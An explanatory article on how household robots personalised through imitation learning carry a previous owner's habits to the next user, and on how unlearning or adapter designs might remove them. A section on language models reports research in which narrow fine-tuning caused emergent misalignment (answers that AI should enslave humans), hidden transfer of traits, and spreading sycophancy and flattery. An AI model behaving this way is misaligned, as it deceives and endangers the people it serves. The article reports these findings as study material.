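# How personalised robots carry over a user's behaviour, and how to remove it

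## How a robot learns from its users

Personalising a robot means changing how it acts to suit one person. Some robots start with a general ability to handle objects and move about, then keep learning from whoever uses them. The user shows the robot how to do a job or corrects it while it works, and software uses recordings of this to change how the robot behaves. This becomes a problem when the robot passes to someone else, because it still behaves as the first user taught it.

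A hypothetical household robot has an arm on a wheeled base. Its first owner, A, has taught it to put plates in the low cupboard beside the sink, to keep to the wall and go behind the sofa on its way from the table, and never to move faster than 0.3 metres per second. A then moves away and leaves the robot to B, who keeps plates on a high shelf, wants the robot to come straight across the room, and finds its pace frustratingly slow. Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a similar example: a robot can lay a table in many ways, but a given user may want one particular arrangement.

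B could put a standing instruction in front of every request ("plates go on the shelf"), which hides A's habit for as long as the instruction is there. B could also correct the robot until it uses the shelf every time, which stops the habit. Removing A's influence takes more, because the robot would have to act like one that A had never taught, even in situations B has not yet encountered. B may be satisfied once the habit stops, but A may want every trace of their home life removed from a machine that now belongs to someone else.

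### The policy and what changes it

A policy is the learned function that chooses the robot's actions based on what the robot senses and what people tell it. In the household case, the policy takes camera images, joint positions and the request "put the plates away" as input, and outputs the next small movement of the arm and wheels. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

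The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes running a policy from training it. While the robot works, each new observation can change its next action without changing the weights. Training changes the weights, and with them later decisions. A robot can also save records in a memory and consult them without changing the weights. A's low cupboard might therefore be recorded in a saved note, in the weights, or in both, and the way to remove it depends on where it is stored.

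Most of the policies discussed in this field learn by imitation. In the plainest version, behaviour cloning, a person performs the task a number of times, and the recording of each performance (a demonstration) pairs every situation with the action the person took there. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

loss = − average of log π(a | h, g)

Here π(a | h, g) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action a, given the recent history of observations h and the task g. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to do what the person did, whether the action reflects skill or taste. A policy that learns from A's recordings how to carry a plate without dropping it therefore also learns to carry it round behind the sofa. Gao and colleagues warn that demonstrations contain the operators' errors and differing styles along with the skill.

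Differing styles also cause a technical problem. If some people grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a robot that averages the two movements may grasp nothing. Many current robots therefore use a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, so that the robot can settle on one grasp or the other.

The base policy is the robot's policy before any user has personalised it. In a modern robot, this may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, an open model used in several studies of unlearning, has about seven billion weights and learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) describes OpenVLA's three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projector converts those features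 into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the movement as a string of tokens, just as it would produce words, with each token standing for a small range of values.

Personalising such a model means fine-tuning it, that is, continuing its training on a much smaller set of recordings, since nobody collects 970,000 demonstrations at home. Gao and colleagues report that adapting OpenVLA to tasks on a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, took between 10 and 150 demonstrations, while another VLA, π0, needed from about five to over a hundred hours of data, depending on the task. So a few dozen recordings from an owner can be enough to change what a very large policy does in that owner's home.

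Fine-tuning all the weights can make the policy worse at tasks it could already do. The robot might learn to use A's cupboard but get worse at opening drawers. Engineers have two common remedies, and both matter later when somebody wants to remove what the robot learned from A.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the base weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, whereas two factors of rank 8 hold 64,000 in total. In the Franka experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, LoRA trained only 1.4% of the parameters and matched full fine-tuning. A's preferences could then occupy a small separate file. The robot's software can also merge the product into W permanently, which does not slow the model down but leaves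 no separate file. Gao and colleagues add that using a small adapter does not guarantee that the robot keeps its earlier skills.

The other remedy is the replay buffer, a store of earlier training data that the software samples each time it retrains the policy. When B starts correcting the household robot, each new round of training mixes B's recordings with older ones, which may well include A's. The method preserves old skills only as far as the stored examples represent them, and it preserves a previous owner's preferences in the same way.

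Any of these updates can help one person and harm another, so Gao and colleagues advise testing a personalised robot separately on its original tasks, on the user it adapted to, and on other users.

### Taking over and nudging

Demonstrations only cover situations that came up while the user was demonstrating. A never let a plate slip, so no recording shows what to do when one slips. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that most later work builds on. The robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot gets into, and training continues on the old and new data together.

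Labelling each moment of a robot's movement is tedious, and in practice people prefer to intervene. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly and colleagues let a human supervisor decide when to do so. In this kind of intervention, a takeover correction, the supervisor watches the robot, takes control when they judge that it has entered an unsafe state, and steers it back to a safe one. The system collects the supervisor's data only while they have uninterrupted control. Takeover corrections were still a standard point of comparison in November 2026. For example, the experiments in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) include a VLA that continues its training on takeover corrections mixed with the original demonstrations.

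A partial correction is gentler. The user nudges the robot while the policy keeps running, and the movement that results is a mixture of the two. One formula covers both kinds:

a = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's action

Here a is the action that the robot carries out and records, and α (alpha), a number above 0 and at most 1, is the strength of the user's correction. At α = 1 the user has full control of the action. At α = 0.3 the action is 30% the user's and 70% the robot's.

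Suppose A has taught the household robot to move at 0.3 metres per second and B wants it to move at 0.8. If B takes over, the recorded speed is 0.8. If B nudges the robot with α = 0.3, the recorded speed is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, of which 0.21 came from the robot. The training software attributes the whole 0.45 to B.

Partial corrections are not a curiosity. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tried them on a real arm that stowed cans in a cupboard and scooped almonds into a bag. Their system sets the mixture afresh at every step. The person gets more control when their movement disagrees with the policy's, when they push harder on the input device, or when the situation looks unlike the training data. The robot executes the blended action and the policy then trains on it. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot did both tasks more reliably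 than one trained on takeovers, by 30 percentage points or more. Fourteen novices also collected data faster by nudging than by taking over, though their data improved the policy less than the researchers' had. A manufacturer would have good reason to choose this kind of correction. (Readers who go to that paper should note that its α runs the other way: 1 means full autonomy for the robot.)

What a system records matters as much as how the person intervenes. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a handle to a robot arm so that a person could push it slightly off course and feel through the handle where the policy was steering it. Their system stores the policy's original command and the person's push as separate entries. A small additional network learns only the pushes, and its output is added to that of the unchanged base policy. Separate entries at least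 let an engineer see which part of a movement came from the person, which a record of only the combined movement does not show.

### Unlearning, and why a policy makes it hard

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles one that never learned from certain data, preferably without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. For the household robot, the forget set would be A's demonstrations and corrections, and the retain set would be the factory's demonstrations and everything B has recorded. Ranjan and Polyzou add a boundary set of near neighbours, which are situations that resemble the unwanted ones but in which the robot should behave as before. For example, if the robot should change how it puts away A's old plates, the boundary set could include putting away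 saucers, which it should keep doing the same way.

Researchers developed most unlearning methods on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later on language models. If a classifier tells plates from bowls in photographs, its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. If A withdraws some photographs, the remaining ones do not change, and neither do the photographs an engineer uses to test the result.

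A policy lacks this independence because its actions determine which situations it meets next. As Ross and colleagues point out, this breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed source. If an edit makes the household robot abandon A's route halfway along the wall, the robot arrives at a spot behind the sofa from which B has never shown it the way to the shelf. It then has to guess its next action, and that guess determines where it must act from next.

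Small errors can grow quickly in this way. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied imitation where actions are continuous quantities such as speeds and angles. They constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps small disturbances when left alone. This is a worst case. Diffusion policies did better in their simulations, especially when the policy committed to several actions at a time, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. Still, an engineer who edits a policy cannot assume that a small change in its weights, or in its outputs on recorded data, means a small change in what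 the robot does over a whole trip.

The usual tests are unreliable for the same reason. An engineer can measure how badly the edited policy now predicts A's recorded actions, and may take a large error as a sign of success. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* that such measures, borrowed from other kinds of model, do not establish what an edit has removed from a policy that acts in a loop with its surroundings.

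The skills also share components. The household robot uses much the same grip and the same interpretation of the camera image for A's cupboard as for B's shelf. According to *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this sharing makes it especially hard to remove one behaviour from a robot while keeping the others, because a change to one can disrupt several that depend on the same parts. Ranjan and Polyzou point out that an unwanted behaviour in a VLA may be spread across the visual encoder, the projector and the language model, so editing one of them can leave the behaviour intact in the others.

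Deleting A's recordings may not be enough. B corrected a robot that A had already shaped, so B's data may also reflect A's behaviour.

Research on making robots unlearn behaviour is recent. In May 2025 Zhu described a "Skill Unlearning" problem, in which a robot that learns throughout its working life must give up behaviour that has proved dangerous or unwelcome. An engineer can correct a robot that follows written rules by adding or changing a rule, but a neural network has no such rules to edit. Zhu called the unlearning of sensorimotor skills an "interesting and unexplored direction". It was almost unexplored, although the literature already included TrajDeleter, a 2025 method for removing recorded trajectories from agents that learn from stored rewards and actions. Dedicated work on robot policies followed in 2026, with *VLA-Forget* in April, the study by Li and colleagues in August,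 the work on sparse features in October, and a simulation of a robot taught by several people in turn in November.

### The simulation by Pathak and Krishna

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked whether an operator can remove one user's corrections from a policy that kept learning from other users. Their experiment provides much of the direct evidence on this question.

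The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Delivery2D, a robot on a flat surface picks up an object on the left, carries it through a low or high gap in a wall, and puts it down in a goal band on the right. The policy receives the positions of the robot, object and goal, and outputs a velocity at each of 150 steps. In Arm3, a three-jointed arm moving in a vertical plane lifts an object from a table, carries it over a block and sets it on a shelf. The policy outputs a velocity for each joint.

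The users are short programs with fixed preferences. In Delivery2D, user A prefers the low gap and a low drop position, while user B prefers the high gap and a high drop position. User C wants the high gap, a middle position and a slow robot. A fourth user, H, is harmful because it wants the object just outside the goal band, so a robot that obeys H fails at its task. In Arm3, the preferences concern whether the elbow points up or down, where on the shelf the object goes, and how fast the joints may turn. H's preferred position is off the shelf. The gap corresponds to the household robot's route past the sofa, and the drop position corresponds to the place for the plates. Speed is a preference in both versions.

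Training begins with a base policy that imitates 200 demonstrations. The users then take turns supervising the robot. In each session, one user watches ten attempts at the task, called episodes, and steps in when the robot does something they dislike, such as heading for the wrong gap or driving off without the object. A takeover user then drives the robot for the rest of the episode. A partial user nudges it for the rest of the episode, according to the formula above, with α = 0.3 in the main experiments.

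After the ten episodes the policy trains for 200 gradient steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights in response to one batch of examples. Every batch has the same make-up:

- 50% comes from the corrections of the session that has just ended;
- 25% comes from the corrections of all earlier sessions, which form the replay buffer;
- 25% comes from the original demonstrations.

In the standard arrangement, users A, B and C have four sessions each. They may take turns (ABCABC...), or each may finish all four sessions before the next user begins, as successive owners of one robot would. The training method resembles one that Smith and colleagues used with real robot arms, which also drew half of each batch from corrections and half from the original demonstrations.

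Pathak and Krishna use programs in place of people because programs can be run again. To learn what the robot would have been like without A, they rerun the entire history with A's sessions left out. B and C then meet a different robot, so they step in at different moments and give different corrections. The final policy is the rerun reference, the target that any removal of A should reach. Nobody could produce it in a real home, because B would have to live through the same months again.

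Two main measures are used to compare policies. The first is the average distance between the actions two policies choose in the same 1,000 situations. Because training involves chance, even two runs on an identical history produce slightly different policies. The typical distance between such runs is the noise floor, and no removal method can be expected to come much closer to the reference than that. The second measure, preference match, is the share of 100 test episodes in which the robot both passes the obstacle on the removed user's preferred side and puts the object down close to that user's chosen spot.

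The experiment is small and simplified, which limits how far its results generalise. Each policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 70,000 weights, compared with OpenVLA's seven billion. Its input is a few exact numbers, whereas a household robot would have camera images. The scripted users never change their minds, and each corrects the robot in only one way. Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that real people are inconsistent and mix takeovers with nudges.

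## How one user's habits reach the next user

After user A passes a household robot on to user B, A's habits can reach B through five routes: the weights that A's recordings changed, recordings left in the replay buffer, a saved profile or memory, corrections that other people gave the robot after A had taught it, and a manufacturer's model trained on data from many homes. Several of these routes can operate at once.

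### Changed weights

Suppose A recorded 40 demonstrations of the request "put the plates away", and the plates went into the low cupboard every time. For simplicity, we treat the choice of place as a single action and assume the base policy gave the cupboard and the high shelf a probability of 0.5 each. The loss for each demonstration is then −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training might raise the cupboard's probability to 0.99, which lowers the loss to 0.01 and leaves the shelf almost no chance. When B says "put the plates away" without naming a place, the policy receives the same words and a similar camera image, so it chooses the cupboard.

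The loss depends on the action, the recent observations and the task, but not on who is asking, so nothing in it ties the preference for the cupboard to user A. Adding a user label to the input is not enough on its own. If every recording carries A's label, a policy that ignores the label fits the recordings as well as one that uses it. The training data also need examples of the same task without A's preference, unless the engineer has built the policy so that the preference applies only when the request includes a particular key.

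Pathak and Krishna measured how strong such a habit can be. In Delivery2D, after the harmful user H had corrected the robot by taking over, the robot's share of trips through H's preferred gap was 66 percentage points higher than that of a robot that had never interacted with H. Every other user in that test preferred the opposite gap. When the users only nudged the robot (α = 0.3), the difference was 17 points.

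### Leaked preference or lost skill

A robot that serves user B badly may be following user A's preferences, or it may have lost some of its general skill while learning from A. These problems need different repairs, and a simple success rate does not distinguish between them.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on how personalisation affects requests that mention no preference. The benchmark adds 37 preferences to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The preferences cover how the robot moves (go slowly, keep away from the stove), how it handles an object (pick it up by the handle), and which object or place it chooses (prefer red things, use the upper drawer for food). A program generates the demonstrations, and people review them. The policy receives two camera images and text naming the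 task and any preference. Each test yields a task success rate and a preference score, which counts as zero whenever the task fails.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the same family as π0, with LoRA adapters. One version trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then only on demonstrations with preferences, roughly like a robot that leaves the factory with general abilities and then learns from one owner. Another version trained on both kinds of data mixed together. On tasks with no stated preference, the sequentially trained version succeeded in 52.33% of attempts, the mixed version in 91.00%, and an off-the-shelf π0.5 in 97.6%.

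For tasks without a stated preference, the paper reports only task success, so it does not establish that this gap comes from preferences leaking into requests that never mentioned them. A robot that picks up every mug by the handle still completes its task, so a leaked preference can go unnoticed among the successes. A robot that fails may have gone for the wrong object out of habit, or it may have dropped the right one. To detect leaked preferences, the researchers would have to score preferences on tasks where nobody had stated any and compare the scores with those of a policy never trained on preferences.

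Another result in the paper does suggest lost skill. The sequential policy also did worse than the mixed one when the request stated a preference, succeeding about 75% of the time compared with 85%. Leaked preferences alone would not obviously cause this, although a policy that has learned dozens of preferences could apply the wrong one. The paper's margins of error come from repeated tests of the same trained policies, so they do not show how much the figures would vary if the training were repeated.

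Mixing in ordinary data reduced success on tasks with a movement preference to 66.88%, compared with 90.00% for a policy trained on preference data alone. In a separate comparison, though, adding matched demonstrations without preferences improved preference learning even when the number of room layouts stayed the same. The researchers suggest that such demonstrations help the policy separate the preference from the surroundings in which it was learned.

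Pathak and Krishna can separate habit from lost skill more cleanly because one of their robots never learned from the removed user, H. In Arm3, the base policy succeeded in 92% of episodes. Learning from the other users' corrections alone reduced this to 60%, and adding H's reduced it to 33%. More than half of the fall would therefore have happened without H, though a buyer who saw only the final robot might attribute all of it to H.

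### Recordings and notes left on the robot

The replay buffer can keep training the robot on A's habits while B is correcting it. Under Pathak and Krishna's training rule, a quarter of each batch comes from earlier sessions. If A has four sessions and then B has four, all with the same number of corrections, that whole quarter comes from A during B's first session. By B's fourth, the buffer holds four of A's sessions and three of B's, so about 14% of each batch (four sevenths of 25%) still comes from A's corrections. In the simulation, old corrections preserved part of a habit that every remaining user opposed.

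If the robot's software has stored A's preference in a profile, such as "keeps plates in the low cupboard", and adds this note to every request, the policy receives it with B's requests too. A companion robot might keep a similar profile of the person it talks to. The habit lasts as long as the software keeps using the note, and B may not know the note exists.

The effect of a leftover note depends on the policy that receives it. In the LIBERO-PeRM tests, when the request stated a preference, the off-the-shelf π0.5 had a preference score of 37.92%, which rose to 82.48% after fine-tuning on demonstrations with preferences. For preferences about objects and places, which most resemble the contents of a household profile, the score rose from 19.12% to 85.22%. A forgotten profile would therefore affect B more on a robot whose maker had trained it to follow profiles.

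### Corrections from other people

Even B's own corrections can carry A's habits. In the earlier example, B's first nudge (α = 0.3) raised the recorded speed from 0.3 metres per second to 0.45, on the way to the 0.8 that B wants. Suppose the policy learns exactly the speed recorded in each round. The next nudge then gives 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.555, and after n rounds the recorded speed is

0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ

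After five rounds the robot moves at about 0.72, which may be fast enough for B to stop correcting it. An engineer then deletes everything A recorded and trains a fresh policy on B's five rounds of corrections. Those corrections average about 0.61, so the new robot is slower than B ever wanted and slower than the one it replaces, even though all of its training data came from B. This would happen even if the robot had left the factory with a speed of 0.8, which B would never have needed to correct.

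When B takes over from the robot, the recorded actions are B's own, but A still influences where they happen. If the robot goes behind the sofa because A taught it to, B takes over behind the sofa, and the recordings start there. Pathak and Krishna compared the remaining users' takeovers in Delivery2D with and without the removed user. The users took over for somewhat different reasons and in different places, though no more often. The effect was small. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the mix of reasons shifted by 0.055 more than chance variation in training would explain.

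The difference in where users stepped in disappeared when each user finished all their sessions before the next user began, which is the arrangement closest to a resale. So if people correct the robot by taking over, this route probably matters more in a home where several people take turns teaching it than after a sale.

### A manufacturer's shared model

A manufacturer could collect recordings from many homes and train its next base policy on them. A's habits could then reach people who have never been near A's robot. Resetting B's robot to the newest factory policy might even restore one of A's habits.

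Data from other homes would usually dilute A's habits. If a thousand households record where they put plates and only A uses the low cupboard, A's choice has little weight in the average loss. But if A's kitchen is the only one in the collection with a sliding cupboard door, the policy can learn how to open sliding doors only from A's recordings, and the next owner of such a cupboard may get a robot that opens it exactly as A did. A person's share of the training data is therefore a poor measure of their influence on the robot's behaviour in any particular situation.

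*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a comparable incident at OpenAI, in which a quirk trained into one of a language model's personas, the characters it can adopt, appeared throughout the deployed model.

Neither robot study documents a resold robot that behaved in someone's home as its former owner had taught it. The users in Pathak and Krishna's study are programs, and the LIBERO-PeRM demonstrations come from a simulator. The two studies make carry-over plausible for a real household robot, but they don't show how common it is.

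### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have studied carry-over far more in language models than in robots. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task sometimes changes behaviour unrelated to that task. Researchers call the harmful form "emergent misalignment".

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

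Their control experiments are more relevant to the household robot. The effect did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers, not on their content alone. A's demonstrations of where the plates go are much closer to the harmless controls than to the unrequested insecure code.

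In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently when the training was repeated with another random seed. They also point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

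The two groups disagree about whether stopping the training early is a remedy. Betley and colleagues, who followed one Qwen model through its training, doubt that it would work, because the model was still improving at its task as the misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in seven combinations of model and random seed. In five of them, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, hostile prompts made one of the early-stopped models behave much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may sometimes only make the misalignment harder to bring out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that other remedies also reduce the misalignment, but some of it reappears in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

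A success rate can hide differences in how personalised robots behave, just as an overall misalignment score can for other models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. They found that models with similar overall scores could behave very differently, and that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

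Milder traits spread too, and they are a better comparison for an owner's preferences. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned a character in one subject area and then showed it in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confidently stated fabrications appeared more strongly than malice. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) appeared about as often in subject areas outside the training data as in those inside it, across four pairs of areas.

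The data in these studies differed from one owner's ordinary data. The traits were deliberate and uniform, and Betley and colleagues note that most of the datasets behind emergent misalignment were at least partly synthetic, whereas an owner supplies a few dozen recordings of harmless housework. The research gives no reason to expect that a robot will turn malicious because A likes the low cupboard, but it does support testing tasks that A never taught. For example, A's preference for moving plates slowly might also show up when the robot carries laundry.

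### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune a "student", which was the same model without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, about 10% of its student's answers were misaligned, even though the student's training data were plain numbers.

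The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. A simple version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the network's outputs on the training inputs respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The product of this step with the teacher's change is

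Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's weights move in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument covers only one small training step, so it does not establish how much of the trait will appear after full training.

How much of a trait carries over varies a great deal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in a Qwen model and found it weaker in a Gemma model. In the most striking case, the Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But students named some animals less often after training on numbers from a model that favoured them, chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did, and a Ministral model showed almost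 no effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits also passed through paraphrases in ordinary language, but strongly for only two of five animals.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on the settings of the LoRA adapter, disappears when training adjusts all the weights, and requires similar contexts in training and testing. If that is right, subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait, but it could still occur in robots because LoRA is a common way to personalise them.

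A's own demonstrations do not fit this pattern, because they come from a person and not from a network that shares the robot's starting weights. Recordings of what the robot did after A taught it fit better. A manufacturer might collect successful runs from A's robot and use them to train a new policy from the same base. In principle, runs of the robot sweeping the floor could then pass on some of the way it handles plates. These experiments used language models and small image classifiers, so this is a conjecture for robots.

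### Negative transfer

What a robot learned earlier can also make it worse at learning or doing something new, even if it doesn't repeat anyone's habits. This is called negative transfer. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to learning methods that rely on similarities that do not exist. In the paper's example, engineers took a model of how one quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) responds to commands and used it to control another with quite different physical properties. The second drone flew worse than it did with a basic controller that did not use the model.

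The household robot would show negative transfer if B needed 60 corrections to teach it to fold towels, when a new robot would have needed only 30. This could happen even if the robot never put a plate in the low cupboard. LIBERO-PeRM contains a possible example. A policy trained on ordinary LIBERO data before the preference data reached about 75% success on tasks with preferences, while a policy trained on the preference data alone reached 85%. The earlier training may have reduced the success rate, but one trained policy of each kind is weak evidence.

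To test for negative transfer, an engineer has B teach the same new task to A's old robot and an unused one, then compares how quickly and how well they learn it. To test for carry-over, the engineer gives both robots a request that can be met in several ways and checks whether A's old robot chooses A's way more often than the unused one does. A robot can have either problem without the other. Removing A's influence should end the carry-over, but it will fix slow learning only if A's teaching caused it.

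## Building personalisation so that it can be taken out

Before A first switches on the household robot, its manufacturer has decided where the robot will store what A teaches it. The robot might store A's preferences as a written note, as a number that goes into the policy, as an adapter, behind a password, or in the policy's own weights. This choice largely determines what someone must do later to remove A's preferences, and what else the robot loses as a result.

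### Notes and numbers

A preference is easiest to remove if it is stored outside the policy's weights. If the software keeps a user's preferences as notes in a profile, and does not also train the policy on that user's corrections, the policy stays the same. Deleting the profile then gives the next user exactly the robot that left the factory.

Getting a policy to act on such notes is difficult. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) put the word "high" in front of the instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, and the simulated arm carried objects only about 2 millimetres higher. A manufacturer can do better by training the policy on demonstrations of many preferences before anyone buys the robot, preferably mixed with ordinary demonstrations, as in the LIBERO-PeRM tests. None of those demonstrations come from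 A. But Li and colleagues found that their trained policies still had trouble applying a preference to new tasks and handling conflicting preferences, and a household profile could soon hold a dozen notes. Their benchmark also leaves out anything a user can't put into words. For example, A may have steered the robot behind the sofa without ever telling it to go there.

Some preferences are a matter of degree, such as how hard to press when wiping a table. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, represent a preference of this kind as a single number, z. During training, a network called the style encoder reads a whole demonstration and reduces it to one value of z. The policy receives that value along with the robot's sensor readings and learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Since a firm wipe and a gentle one involve different actions in the same situation, the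 policy can fit both only if z tells it which one to perform. A second term in the loss spaces out the values:

loss = imitation loss + λ × average of (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β·dᵢⱼ)²

Here dᵢⱼ is the average distance between the robot's states in demonstrations i and j, β is a scale that training also adjusts, and λ sets the term's weight. As a result, equal changes in z produce roughly equal changes in the movement. After training, a language model replaces the encoder. It receives the range of z, the current value and a description of the two ends, and picks a new value when a user asks for "a bit more pressure".

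Robledo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that learned to wipe from 30 demonstrations, and on a real arm that learned from 15 demonstrations to help a person fold a T-shirt. They requested several degrees of pressure or tightness, including some absent from the demonstrations. The TacStyle policies came closer to the requested style than policies that took the words directly and had labels only for the two extremes. When those policies had labels for every style in the training data, they did about as well as TacStyle. Each TacStyle policy handled one task and one kind of preference, and a second language model wrote the requests in place of real users.

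The researchers did not study removal, but their design makes it simple. If none of A's demonstrations were used in training, A influences the policy only through one number, which an engineer can reset to the default.

Requests such as "slightly tighter" can carry one user's setting over to the next, because the language model is instructed to move the dial 10 to 20% of the range from its current value. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and A left the dial at 0.8. When B first asks for a slightly tighter fold, the robot moves the dial to about 0.95. If the dial had started in the middle, the same request would have moved it to about 0.65. Resetting the robot therefore has to clear the current value as well as any saved profile.

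### One adapter for one user

A route past the sofa does not fit on a dial, and A may be unable to describe it, so the robot has to learn it through training. A LoRA adapter keeps the result apart from the base policy. In each adapted layer the weights are

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the base policy's weight matrix and BA is the adapter's product of two thin matrices (the letters have nothing to do with the two owners). At rank 16, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs gains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 it already holds.

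Training starts with BA equal to zero, as *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (2024) explains, and never changes W₀. To remove the adapter, the software stops adding BA, which leaves W = W₀ in every layer. Given the same input and random seed, the robot then chooses the same action it would have chosen when it left the factory, even in situations nobody has tested. If user A was the only person who ever taught the robot, the restored policy is also the rerun reference, because without user A nobody would have changed the base policy.

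The restoration is exact only if the engineer has kept BA separate from W₀ or saved a copy of the original W₀. The engineer must also have saved the original values of any ordinary weights trained alongside the adapter, such as those of the output layer.

B also loses everything else in the adapter. Over a year, A may have taught the robot to open a stiff drawer and to catch a plate that is starting to slip. Those skills are stored in the same matrices as the preference for the low cupboard. Anything B has taught the robot through the same adapter is lost too. The robot is then free of A's influence, but B has to teach it to open the drawer again.

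A manufacturer might try to avoid this by putting preferences in a small, separate adapter. Tcheng and Zhu's results suggest that a very small adapter can hold a preference. They froze OpenVLA-OFT, a model with seven billion weights, and trained adapters with between 8 and 384 adjustable numbers in total. They trained by trial and error, rewarding the model for carrying objects higher and penalising it for failing the task too often. One adapter with 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 120 mm and 135 mm on its two training tasks, at 92% success, and by 74 mm on a task it had not been trained on.

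That adapter also reduced the average success rate on the eight tasks it wasn't trained on from 96% to 24%, so even a tiny adapter can disturb behaviour unrelated to the preference. Setting the adapter's numbers to zero removes both the preference and the damage, as long as no other adapter depends on it.

### Several adapters on one robot

In a shared home, each person could have their own adapter, and the owner could delete it when that person moves out. Pathak and Krishna tried this in their simulation. They kept the base policy fixed and gave each user a rank-4 adapter on both hidden layers, which trained only during that user's sessions. On Arm3, the robot succeeded in 76% of episodes with all its adapters and in 2% after they deleted one user's adapter. An earlier run on Delivery2D ended with a success rate of 14%.

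The adapters failed because each had trained while the others were active. With three users, a layer's weights are

W = W₀ + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

where D(A) is the change that user A's adapter makes, and so on. When B corrects the robot, training adjusts only D(B), but the error that training reduces comes from the robot as a whole. D(B) therefore learns whatever B still finds missing from a robot that already contains the other two adapters.

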